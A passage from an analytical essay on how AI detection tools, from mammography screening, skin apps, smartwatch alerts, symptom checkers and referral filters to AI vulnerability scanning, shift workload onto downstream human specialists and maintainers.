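| Extra high risk (also counted in row above) | 490 | 136 | 4 |

A second reading of the mammograms from the 30,464 women with the lowest scores could have found very few more cancers, so the trial gave up little by dropping it. Skipping this reading may also have avoided some false alarms, because each additional reader might see something suspicious in a healthy breast.

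The radiologists also made every recall decision themselves. If the program had automatically recalled everyone with a score of 10, it would have recalled 3,800 women in the full trial instead of 1,110. Even in the extra-high-risk group, the radiologists recalled only 39% of the women. In the earlier analysis, 72% of the women they recalled from that group had cancer.

Several other choices limited the influence of false marks. The program showed no marks on the 70% or so of mammograms with the lowest scores, and radiologists read each image without marks before turning them on. The MASAI team did want the scores to sway radiologists, an effect that designers of such systems often worry about. They expected radiologists to be less inclined to recall a woman whose mammogram had a low score, and to look harder at mammograms with high scores.

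The trial compared the whole arrangement with standard reading, so nobody knows how much each choice contributed. Results from older marking software suggest that these choices mattered. Lång and colleagues report that the older software increased false positives and that its costs could not be justified. Warren and colleagues cite a British study in which it made 1.59 false marks per case, compared with 0.12 for the newer program they tested.

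MASAI's radiologists were mostly very experienced, and their programme recalled about 2% of women even without AI, about half the rate in British and German studies. Radiologists who are less cautious about recalling women might recall more of them in response to the same AI scores.

### A larger study in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but they could choose to use a program from the company Vara. It labelled 59% of mammograms in the AI group as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the program rated highly suspicious, it showed an alert prompting them to reconsider.

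This alert appeared for only 2,233 of 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077, and 541 of those women were eventually recalled, which found 204 cancers. About 38% of these recalls found cancer, more than twice the usual share. The alert appeared only after the radiologist had made a decision, so it interrupted only when it might change the outcome.

After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, so the share of recalled women who had cancer was higher with AI, at 17.9% compared with 14.9%. Consensus meetings were about equally common with and without AI. Biopsies were 8% more common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

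This is weaker evidence than MASAI because the radiologists chose when to use the program. Some used it to go quickly through the mammograms labelled normal, then switched to other software for the difficult ones. The result also depends heavily on the adjustment. Before it, the AI group had more recalls, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4, and a slightly lower PPV. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, chose their method after learning about the radiologists' habits. They checked it with simulations and several alternative analyses, which gave similar answers. The recall finding is believable, particularly alongside MASAI, but would not be very convincing alone.

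Using AI in the study also did not directly reduce the number of readings. In a hypothetical scenario where nobody read the mammograms the AI labelled normal, readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 17% higher than without AI.

### Fewer readings and more arbitration

Warren and colleagues tested a Google program as a replacement for the second reader, using old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. They combined the program's decision with the first reader's original decision and applied each centre's arbitration rules. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated the cases. The results did not affect the women's care, which had finished years earlier.

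| | Centre 1, two people | Centre 1, person and AI | Centre 2, two people | Centre 2, person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by people | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Share of women recalled | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.2% |

Human readings fell by half at both centres. Arbitrations rose by 142% at centre 1, which arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at centre 2, which already arbitrated every suspected cancer. The table leaves out the 9% of women whose images the program could not process, who would still need two human readers.

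Centre 1 saved 18 readings for each additional arbitration, so total time falls unless an arbitration takes more than 18 times as long as a reading. Warren and colleagues estimate savings of 36% and 44% at the two centres. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the same arrangement for 115,973 women at five services and found that readings fell by 46%, arbitration readings rose by 60%, and total reader time fell by 32%.

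A fall in total time helps only if the staff whose time is saved can do the extra arbitration. Kelly and colleagues note that some British services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. At such a service, AI would save radiographers time but send more cases to their senior colleagues. If centre 1's arbitrators already used more than about 41% of the time they had for arbitration, a 142% rise would take them over capacity. The women awaiting arbitration would also be those most likely to have cancer, so delaying their cases would do more harm than delaying the reading of routine mammograms.

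The arbitrators kept the extra false alarms from reaching the assessment clinics. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI flagged nearly 12% of women without cancer, compared with 9% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figure was a little over 3% for both pairings.

But the arbitrators also removed most of the benefit that AI might have brought. The first reader and AI together had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but after arbitration only 9% would have led to a recall. In about four in ten of the cancers that AI flagged and the arbitrators dismissed, AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to doubt it. Kelly and colleagues' simulation had predicted an 18% to 20% rise in detection. When people arbitrated, detection barely changed, at 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 7.6.

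How many examinations need arbitration depends heavily on the threshold at which AI flags a mammogram. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated AI as one of two readers for 122,969 Norwegian examinations. When AI flagged as many mammograms as an average radiologist, the share going to consensus rose from 8.8% to 10.4%. In a second scenario, it rose to 14.2%.

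Kelly and colleagues also ran the Google program live at 12 London sites, without showing its results to the staff making decisions. They had set its thresholds using mammograms from about eight years earlier. In the first two weeks, the program would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the reason for the difference.

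The team had decided that AI should recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader, and that arbitrations should stay below 2.5 times their usual number. After they raised the thresholds, the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, but one service still missed the recall target. As with the Dutch bowel test, a threshold that had looked right in older data produced far more referrals than planned. If the program had been making real decisions, the arbitrators would have noticed the extra work within days.

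### The same software in two roles

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested one program in several roles on the same 10,889 women in Aberdeen. In live use it was an extra reader. After two people had finished with a mammogram, the program could send it back for another look if they had decided against a recall.

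It sent back 1,345 mammograms, or about one in eight. Reviewers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, of which seven were invasive. That is 122 additional reviews for each cancer. Most were quick, with 63% taking 30 seconds or less, but the number of readings rose by 6% and recalls by 11%. (Eisemann and colleagues mention an earlier study of AI as a third reader, by Ng and colleagues, in which most of the additional cancers were aggressive.)

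The team then used the recorded scores to simulate triage. If AI had replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall, readings would have fallen by 37% and recalls by 12%, and the programme would still have found every cancer that double reading found. Combining this triage with the extra reader would have kept all 11 additional cancers, left recalls about the same and cut readings by up to 31%. The reduction would be 19% if three people reviewed each case that AI sent back.

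Better detection does not have to overload specialists. The program in Aberdeen was equally accurate in both roles, and whether it added work depended on what existing work the clinic dropped. MASAI had shown this with real screening decisions, using the program's low-risk ratings to cut readings and the cases it flagged to find more cancers. A service with only one reader, or whose follow-up staff have no spare time, has less scope to offset any added work.

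*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis from 2026, found the same pattern across studies. Triage reduced recalls by 11% on average without reducing the number of cancers detected. Where AI replaced a reader, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The largest rises came from studies that left out the arbitrators and recalled a woman if either the person or the AI was suspicious.

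AI can also create follow-up work. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, women with a negative mammogram had an additional MRI scan if AI rated them high risk. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had the scan. This may well be a good use of MRI scanners, but a programme that adopts it must provide the extra scans, and its specialists will have no less reading to do.

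### Programmes with one reader

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading for AI to replace. *Multistage AI driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance* covers 577,742 American mammograms from before and after clinics introduced DeepHealth's AI program. General radiologists read 365,811 of them, and breast specialists read the rest. In the company's announcement of the paper, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, Axente (2026) says that the general radiologists' cancer detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 mammograms, about the level of specialists using the same program.

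That could relieve breast specialists, if clinics no longer need them to read routine mammograms. But an increase of 1.2 cancers detected per 1,000 women is small next to American recall rates, which are often above 10%. If the recall rate rose by one percentage point, clinics would see ten more women for every 1,000 screened.

A smaller American comparison found much less benefit. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that the recall rate rose from 12.3% to 12.8% after a clinic introduced AI, and cancer detection rose from 6.7 to 7 per 1,000. Neither change was statistically significant. If both were real, there would be about 17 additional recalls for each additional cancer detected, compared with about one in MASAI. Both American studies compare different periods, so other changes at the clinics may have affected the results.

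### Whether the additional cancers needed treatment

Finding more cancers also means more work for surgeons and oncologists, some of which may be unnecessary. MASAI's recalls rose by only 8%, but the number of women needing treatment after screening rose by 29%. If AI only found cancers earlier, the additional women would have needed treatment anyway, and many would have needed more of it. Treating any overdiagnosed cancers took up specialists' time without benefiting the women.

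The main worry is *ductal carcinoma in situ* (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases become invasive, but others, particularly low-grade ones, never do. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 64 cases of DCIS, compared with 43 without AI. None of the increase was low-grade, and 12 of the 21 additional cases were high-grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets MASAI's results as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

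That is probably right for many of the additional cancers, though the panel's case is weaker than it sounds. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the slowest-growing kind. In the German study, DCIS detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, accounting for more than half of the total increase in detection. The rise in invasive cancers there was small enough to be due to chance.

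The interval cancers help limit the estimate of how much overdiagnosis AI added. Over two years, about 82 women in MASAI's AI group had an interval cancer, compared with about 93 in the other group. Adding the cancers found at screening brings the totals to 420 women diagnosed in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 65 women had either a cancer that standard screening would have found later or one that would never have troubled them. Taken at face value, the trial allows for at most about 1.2 additional overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women screened. The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't show how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed, because overdiagnosed cancers count as successes in the calculation.

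The size of the tumours gives some reason for optimism. Counting both screening and interval cancers, the AI group had 82 tumours that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise at an advanced stage, compared with 96 in the other group. Earlier detection could explain this difference, though overdiagnosis could not. The numbers are small enough that it could also be due to chance.

The women's next screening should give a clearer answer. If AI mostly found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other group next time, and surgeons will have treated many of the same women a year or two sooner. If radiologists find as many in both groups, more of the additional treatment was probably unnecessary.

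## Health apps that send people to doctors, and models that filter referrals

When specialists are scarce, a screening programme can raise its threshold, invite fewer people or drop a second reading, but a health service cannot do this for an app on somebody's phone. The company that makes the app sets the threshold, the user decides whether to see a doctor, and the clinic finds out that the app flagged something when the patient arrives. Researchers have counted some of the extra appointments that follow, but the evidence on how these affect other patients' waits comes from models and estimates.

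### A skin-cancer app in the Netherlands

In 2019 a large Dutch health insurer offered 2.2 million adults free use of SkinVision, an app that rates photographs of skin spots as low or high risk. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues compared the insurance claims of 18,960 people who used the app with those of 56,880 similar customers who did not (*An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, 2023).

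| Over one year | App users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Claim for skin cancer or a premalignant lesion | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Claim for a mole or other benign growth | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Biopsies and excisions by GPs, per 1,000 people | 75 | 34 |
| Excisions in hospital, per 1,000 people | 54 | 25 |

For every 1,000 users, about 14 more people had a claim for a cancer or premalignant lesion, and 42 more had one for a benign lesion. Each additional cancer or premalignant lesion detected cost €2,567, including €1,843 spent on benign lesions. The team estimates that a perfectly accurate app would have reduced the cost per detection to €1,119. About a third of the additional detections were premalignant lesions, and finding those early matters less than finding cancer early.

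Some of the extra work came from the nearly 12,000 users who only ever received low-risk ratings. They had cancer claims about as often as non-users, but they were twice as likely to have a claim for a benign growth, and they account for roughly a quarter of the additional benign claims. Smak Gregoor and colleagues suggest that people who try such an app are already more worried about their skin. Some users probably had a particular mole in mind and would have seen a doctor anyway, so the comparison may overstate the app's effect. Claims for unrelated skin conditions were nearly the same in both groups, so the users were not simply people who see dermatologists often.

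Dermatologists also checked photographs remotely and downgraded a third of the app's high-risk ratings. Without these checks, the app would have sent more people to GPs, but the checks also took up specialists' time.

Fewer than 1% of the customers used the app, so it led to only about 800 additional benign claims. At the non-users' rate, 2.2 million people would have about 37,000 such claims a year. If a tenth of the customers had used the app and behaved like the first users, benign claims would have risen by a quarter. The study did not measure waiting times, but with so few users, any effect on them would have been small.

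Dutch patients need a GP's referral to see a dermatologist. Sangers, Wakkee and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 17 GPs and 16 dermatologists for *Mobile health apps for skin cancer triage in the general population*. Some participants doubted that the referral requirement would protect specialists from the apps' false alarms. GPs expected patients to demand a referral because the app had told them to get one. One dermatologist had already received referral letters in which GPs cited the app's rating and gave little sign of having formed their own opinion. Other participants hoped that a sufficiently accurate app would keep people with harmless spots at home.

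Newer research has not settled which of them is right. *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, a randomised trial from 2026, measured whether people trusted the advice and intended to follow it, not how often they then saw a doctor.

### Smartwatch alerts

Many smartwatches use a light sensor to check the wearer's pulse and send an alert if the rhythm suggests *atrial fibrillation*, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. These alerts are rare and fairly accurate. In the Apple Heart Study, which *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* summarises, the watch alerted 2,161 of 419,297 people over about four months. When people got an alert while wearing an ECG patch, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation in 84% of cases.

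In *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025) estimate how much work such alerts could create for heart clinics. About 560 million people own a watch with this sensor. If 0.8% of them receive an alert and each wears an ECG patch for a week, clinics must analyse 31 million days of recordings.

That assumes everyone acts on the alert. In the Apple study, only about a fifth of the people alerted returned a usable patch, and at that rate the total would be closer to 6.5 million days. People may respond more often when they can simply see a doctor. In a study of Huawei watches described in *Wearable health monitoring*, 262 of the 424 people alerted saw a doctor, and 227 of them had atrial fibrillation.

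Johnson and colleagues argue that patch recordings would do more good among patients with a clinical reason for monitoring than among these watch wearers, although PPV alone would give the watch wearers high priority. About a third of the watch wearers who returned a patch had atrial fibrillation, compared with 9% to 10% of unselected patients monitored for a week and 15% to 24% of people who have had a stroke. But many watch wearers are young enough that blood thinners would not help them, while a missed case in someone who has already had a stroke could lead to another. Johnson and colleagues did not measure whether any patient with a clinical reason for monitoring had gone without a patch, and they call for studies of that question.

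They also suggest letting software read the recordings without a technician. In an earlier study with the same lead author, the software was 14 times less likely than technicians to miss an important rhythm problem. But over a week of monitoring, it would produce a false positive in 8% of people, compared with 3% for technicians. Relying on the software would ease the shortage of people to read ECGs, but it would send more healthy people to the doctors who act on the results.

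Studies of actual care have had mixed results. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* followed 16,320 people with known atrial fibrillation for 90 days. Those with wearable devices used more care, particularly ablation, a procedure that destroys the heart tissue causing the faulty rhythm, but their pulse rates were no better controlled. People who buy such devices may also be more willing to have procedures. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch useful for detecting AFib after treatment, study reveals* describes a trial in which patients who wore a watch after ablation had fewer unplanned hospital stays than patients who received standard care.

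Watches also seem more useful when a clinic chooses who wears them. The American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026) describes a Dutch trial of 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke, half of whom wore a watch for six months. According to epocrates' *Smartwatch boosts atrial fibrillation detection in randomized trial* (2026), doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the others. The trial provided remote review of ECGs within 24 hours, which people who buy their own watches do not get. Price and Von Raesfeld's *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors* (2026) warns that these buyers can receive an alert in minutes but wait weeks for a clinical response. It is an editorial that relies on a patient's account rather than data on waits.

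### Choosing between a GP and an emergency department

Chatbots and symptom checkers could reduce demand, because they can also tell people they don't need a hospital. *Sizing the Health System Capacity Problem (2025)* compared what 4,402 users planned to do with the advice an automated tool then gave them. The advice differed from the plan for 73% of users, and in two-thirds of those cases the tool recommended less urgent care. Gellert, Price and colleagues (2025), who work for the company that makes one such tool, found that 74% of users in Australia intended to follow its advice. Neither study recorded where people actually went for care.

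In *Can AI Help Improve Acute Care Operations?*, Ding, Freeman and Hasija (2021) used a *queueing game* to model what could happen if patients acted on such advice whenever it suited them. In a queueing game, each patient's best choice depends on the length of the queue, which depends on what all the patients choose.

The patients in the model have moderately urgent symptoms, such as chest pain or shortness of breath. Some need an emergency department and the rest could see a GP, but patients can only guess which group they are in. In the paper's main example, 37 people fall ill in each period. Thirty think a GP will do, and 20% of them are wrong. The other seven think they need an emergency department, and 25% of them are wrong.

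Each patient chooses the option with the lower expected cost, counting both fees and time spent waiting. A GP visit costs 124, made up of a fee of 40 and a wait worth 84. An emergency visit initially costs 233, with a fee of 174 and a wait worth 59. Anyone who sees a GP but turns out to need the hospital pays for both. If *b* is the patient's chance of needing emergency care, *G* the cost of a GP visit and *E* the cost of an emergency visit, the patient goes straight to the emergency department when

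(1 − *b*) × *E* < *G*.

People who need the hospital will pay for that visit whether or not they see a GP first. A patient who goes straight there avoids the GP's fee and wait but risks an emergency visit that a GP could have prevented. With these costs, patients go straight to the hospital if they think they have more than about a 47% chance of needing it, so at first both groups follow their own guesses.

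Suppose a free tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 80%. Among the 30 people who had planned to see a GP, it recommends emergency care to 4.8 of the six who need it and 4.8 of the 24 who don't. A person who gets this advice has an even chance of needing the hospital. Half of 233 is about 116, which is less than 124, so it makes sense for that person to go straight to the hospital.

It does not make sense for the system as a whole. One more emergency visit costs the hospital 100 and the patient 59 in waiting time, and it adds waits worth 118 for other patients, for a total of 277. Half of that is about 139, more than the cost of a GP visit. The patient's fee covers the hospital's cost but only part of the other patients' lost time.

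As more of these people go straight to the hospital, the wait there grows. Once about 62% have gone, the rest no longer gain by joining them. The emergency wait is then a quarter longer than before the tool, and the total cost is slightly higher. If everyone in this group had seen a GP first, the tool would have lowered the total cost by 1%.

The table applies the paper's equations and example values to tools that all have a sensitivity of 80%.

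| Specificity of the tool | Emergency visits | GP visits | Emergency wait | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 13.0 | 30.0 | 8.5 | – |
| 75% | 11.9 | 32.0 | 7.1 | −0.8% |
| 80% | 14.6 | 26.5 | 10.6 | +0.6% |
| 82% | 15.9 | 23.4 | 12.6 | +1.7% |
| 85% | 15.1 | 24.1 | 11.4 | −1.3% |
| 90% | 13.8 | 25.4 | 9.6 | −5.7% |

Between 75% and 82%, better advice makes the outcome worse, because more people trust a recommendation that is still wrong about half the time. At 90%, the saved GP visits outweigh the crowding, because enough of the people who go straight to the hospital need to be there.

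The tool with the lowest specificity recommends emergency care to 15 of the 37 patients, yet only five go straight to the hospital, compared with seven without a tool. Patients learn little from a recommendation that common, so most who had planned to see a GP still do. They learn more from advice to see a GP, and some who had planned to go to the hospital see a GP instead. Ding and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies that similarly found that symptom checkers tended to recommend emergency care but patients were inclined to see a GP instead.

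The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that patients know the average waits and the tool's accuracy, and that they combine the tool's advice with their own guess exactly as probability theory prescribes. It also assumes that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the patients' own, and that GP waits stay the same however many people come, although in many places GPs are the scarcer resource. It treats each hour of delay as equally bad whether or not the patient needs emergency care, so it leaves out any medical harm from sending an emergency patient to a GP first. It also excludes the most urgent patients, on the grounds that hospitals treat them first anyway. I would conclude from the model that the reversal is possible, but give much less weight to the accuracy levels at which it occurs.

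Ding and colleagues propose two remedies. Hospitals could raise the emergency fee so that patients take account of the delay they cause, but the fee would have to change with every update to the tool, and people with real emergencies would pay it too. Alternatively, the tool's maker could choose the threshold that minimises the total cost to patients and providers, rather than one that gives fixed weights to false positives and false negatives. In their simulations, this worked almost as well as changing both the threshold and the fee. They also want regulators to consider re-evaluating each new version, since a more accurate one can undo an earlier benefit. They think it may be better not to introduce a tool that is not very accurate if the health service can't estimate the costs and waits involved. An updated version of the paper, *Can predictive technology help improve acute care operations?*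 (Ding, Freeman and Hasija, 2023), again warns against off-the-shelf tools and recommends adapting them to the local service.

### Whether AI diagnosis will lengthen waits

Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, argued more broadly in 2026 that AI may get one patient a quicker diagnosis while delaying everyone else's, because doctors and patients who use it may ask for more tests. He has the same worry about full-body scans that people buy for themselves, because any abnormal finding will need a standard scan or a biopsy.

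Ranji's evidence is RAND's study of the blood test for many cancers, which, as he says, had nothing to do with AI. For his argument to hold, AI must increase testing, and the extra testing must lengthen waits. Ranji says nobody knows whether AI-assisted diagnosis leads to more tests, though he finds it plausible. Users of the Dutch skin app had about twice as many biopsies and excisions as non-users, which is some support for this first step. The RAND study is weaker evidence for the second step than he suggests, because there were probably too few positive blood tests to explain most of the delays. He also doesn't consider that AI might rule out disease without a test, as some of the Dutch doctors hoped. Ranji uses AI in his practice and is cautiously optimistic about it.

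### Filtering referrals in Brazil

A health service can also put a model between the family doctor and the specialist to limit referrals. In the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, family doctors send about 72,000 referrals a month through an electronic system. Trained gatekeepers, many of them doctors, check each one against a protocol, then approve it or ask for more information.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* (Vergara, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that makes the same decision from the family doctor's written notes. The researchers trained it on 45,039 past referrals in five specialties, including urology and rheumatology, and tested it on 1,750 referrals from the state capital, Porto Alegre. Two experienced physicians had agreed on the right decision for each test referral, but they initially disagreed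 on a fifth of them, so the standard is uncertain.

A positive result here is an approval. Sensitivity is the share of complete, justified referrals that the model approves, and specificity is the share of incomplete or unjustified referrals that it holds back.

| | Model | Human gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.716 | 0.522 |
| Specificity | 0.801 | 0.340 |
| Sensitivity | 0.542 | 0.897 |
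| PPV of an approval | 0.568 | 0.397 |

The 19-percentage-point gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Only about a third of the referrals deserved immediate approval, so a filter that approved none would have had an accuracy of 0.67. The gatekeepers were less accurate than that because they approved nearly three-quarters of all referrals. Raising the model's threshold from 50% to 80% would leave its accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.717, while cutting its approvals from about 22,000 a month to 6,000.

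The effect on specialists depends on what happens to the roughly 50,000 referrals the model does not approve. Vergara and colleagues discuss sending them to the gatekeepers for review and returning them to the family doctor with a request for more information. The estimates below apply the accuracy figures from Porto Alegre to the whole state and assume that the model and the gatekeepers make mistakes independently.

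| Referrals per month | Gatekeepers only | Model approves, gatekeepers review the rest | Model approves, the rest go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by gatekeepers | 72,000 | 49,600 | 0 |
| Approved at first | 53,100 | 57,700 | 22,400 |
| Approved wrongly | 32,000 | 35,300 | 9,600 |
| Held back wrongly | 2,400 | 1,100 | 10,800 |

If the gatekeepers review the rest as they do now, the model saves them almost a third of their reading but cannot reduce the specialists' work. Every referral the gatekeepers would have approved still gets through, and the model also lets through some they would have stopped. A filter with a higher PPV than the humans it assists could therefore lengthen the queue for specialists. The gatekeepers might use the saved time to judge the remaining referrals more strictly, but the study did not test this.

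If the model's refusals stand, specialists receive far fewer unsuitable referrals. But family doctors would have to answer about 50,000 requests for information a month instead of 19,000, and 10,800 patients a month whose referrals were ready would have to wait for another round. Some specialties would be affected more than others, because the model held back 28% of justified referrals in rheumatology and 63% in proctology.

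Vergara and colleagues call immediate approval a conservative use of the model because its mistakes lead to unnecessary appointments rather than delayed ones. That is true for the patient whose referral the model approves, but where appointments are scarce, an unnecessary one delays another patient. *Telemedicine as support for primary care referrals to neurologists* reports that the average wait for a neurologist in Porto Alegre was 342 days in December 2018, although neurology was not among the five specialties. Vergara and colleagues describe the effects on the health system as speculative and are designing a prospective trial with the local health authority.

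A wrong decision can harm a patient more in Chile, where the law sets maximum waits for 85 health problems. Staff read each referral to decide whether it qualifies, and a mistake puts the patient on a much slower list. *Supporting the classification of patients in public hospitals in Chile* describes a model that public hospitals use to support this decision. In seven months of voluntary use, the model corrected the classification of 87 patients. These corrections moved patients between lists without adding to the specialists' total workload.

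## AI-found software flaws and the people who must fix them

Most software projects have nobody between whoever finds a flaw and the person who must fix it, unlike Rio Grande do Sul, where gatekeepers stand between family doctors and specialists. During 2026, AI models found flaws in widely used software much faster than people could repair them. At some projects, most of the reports describe real problems, so false alarms can't be the main cause of overload. These projects are therefore a good place to check whether a model's accurate reports can overload people.

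### From a report to an installed fix

Much of the world's software relies on open-source code, which anyone may read, use and change. The people who look after a project are its *maintainers*. *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from the Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega programme, describes those who handle security reports as mostly unpaid volunteers. The code-hosting site GitHub sends a private report to whoever administers the project, usually one person.

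That person first has to decide whether the problem is real, and whether it is a *vulnerability*, which an attacker could use, or an ordinary bug. If it is a vulnerability, the maintainers grade its severity, write and test a fix, identify the affected versions and publish an advisory, usually with an entry in the international CVE catalogue. They include the fix in a new release, which everyone who uses the software then has to install.

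Assessing a report is often the slowest step. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for transferring data that has perhaps thirty billion installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he says that assessment takes hours to days per report and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Better reports take longer to assess, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

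By 29 October 2026 the CVE catalogue had gained 88,601 entries that year, 125% more than by the same date in 2025.

### False reports, then true ones

For seven years curl ran a *bug bounty*, which pays people who report real vulnerabilities. It paid over $90,000 for 81 discoveries, according to AISLE, a company whose AI also finds flaws. False reports generated by language models heavily burdened the project in 2025. One report shown in Stenberg's slides attributed a crash that never happened to a nonexistent function. He ended the bounty on February 1, 2026. AI was already finding real flaws by then, including some that other tools had missed, he said in a conference talk covered in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026).

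The false reports then nearly stopped, but the total number of reports went up. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the change to March and says that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the rate before that. By late May the team was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026), *The pressure*.

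In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, after a maintainer signed the project up. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts. The table compares them with curl's other reports in 2026, using the confirmation rate from *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of his April post.

| Verdict | Earlier reports in 2026 | Anthropic's 45 findings |
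|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15–16% | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bug | about 43% | 36 (80%) |
| Neither | about 41% | 4 (9%) |

The PPV of Anthropic's findings was therefore 91% if any real problem counts as a true case, and 11% if only vulnerabilities by curl's standard count. The curl team had recently made that standard stricter, and it graded all five vulnerabilities as low severity. One of the four wrong findings included a suggested change that would have created the weakness described in the finding. The maintainers had not yet dealt with 11 of the bugs when Stenberg wrote.

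Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and Django told Stenberg in a poll that they were seeing the same improvement, but not every project has. Lodash, a popular JavaScript library, closes about 95% of its reports without accepting them, even though many include a demonstration that runs. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes an October survey by the Linux Foundation, which found that poor AI-generated material still affects large projects most and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern.

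### Project Glasswing's two queues

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It gave about 50 partner organisations access to the model and scanned open-source projects itself. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and a copy of its public dashboard on the Openwall (2026) mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

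| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. If that was the most they could patch, utilisation was above 6.

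Candidate flaws also wait for review before they are reported. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them, but only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers this way. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 reports directly, without the independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them. About 28,000 candidates had been neither checked by the firms nor sent directly, and Anthropic calls human review the limiting step.

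In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. It was still early in the 90 days that finders usually wait before publishing a flaw, Anthropic had missed some patches in its count, and maintainers were already overloaded. A high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

The November figures make the first reason less convincing. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these will have been duplicates, mistakes or flaws that the maintainers chose not to fix. The overall patch rate of 12% is weaker evidence, because many reports were recent. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 2,096 reported but unfixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in September and 4,866 in November.

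In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity is harsher about the project. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, he found 217 marked as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. His count of fixes is lower than Anthropic's 629, perhaps because the ledger lags behind the dashboard. He also questions the 94.2% figure, which by Anthropic's definition includes real flaws that someone had already reported. These duplicates count as true positives, but maintainers still have to read them and learn nothing new from them.

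### When higher precision stops helping

Suppose it takes *t* hours to assess and fix a real flaw and *w* hours to dismiss a false report. Along with each real flaw come (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false reports, so the total work for each real flaw is

*t* + *w* × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.

If *t* is ten hours and *w* is one, each real flaw takes 19 hours of work at a PPV of 10%, 11 hours at 50% and just over 10 at 94%. Most of the saving comes from raising PPV from 10% to 50%. Above that, the workload depends almost entirely on how many real flaws are reported, and a better model finds more of them.

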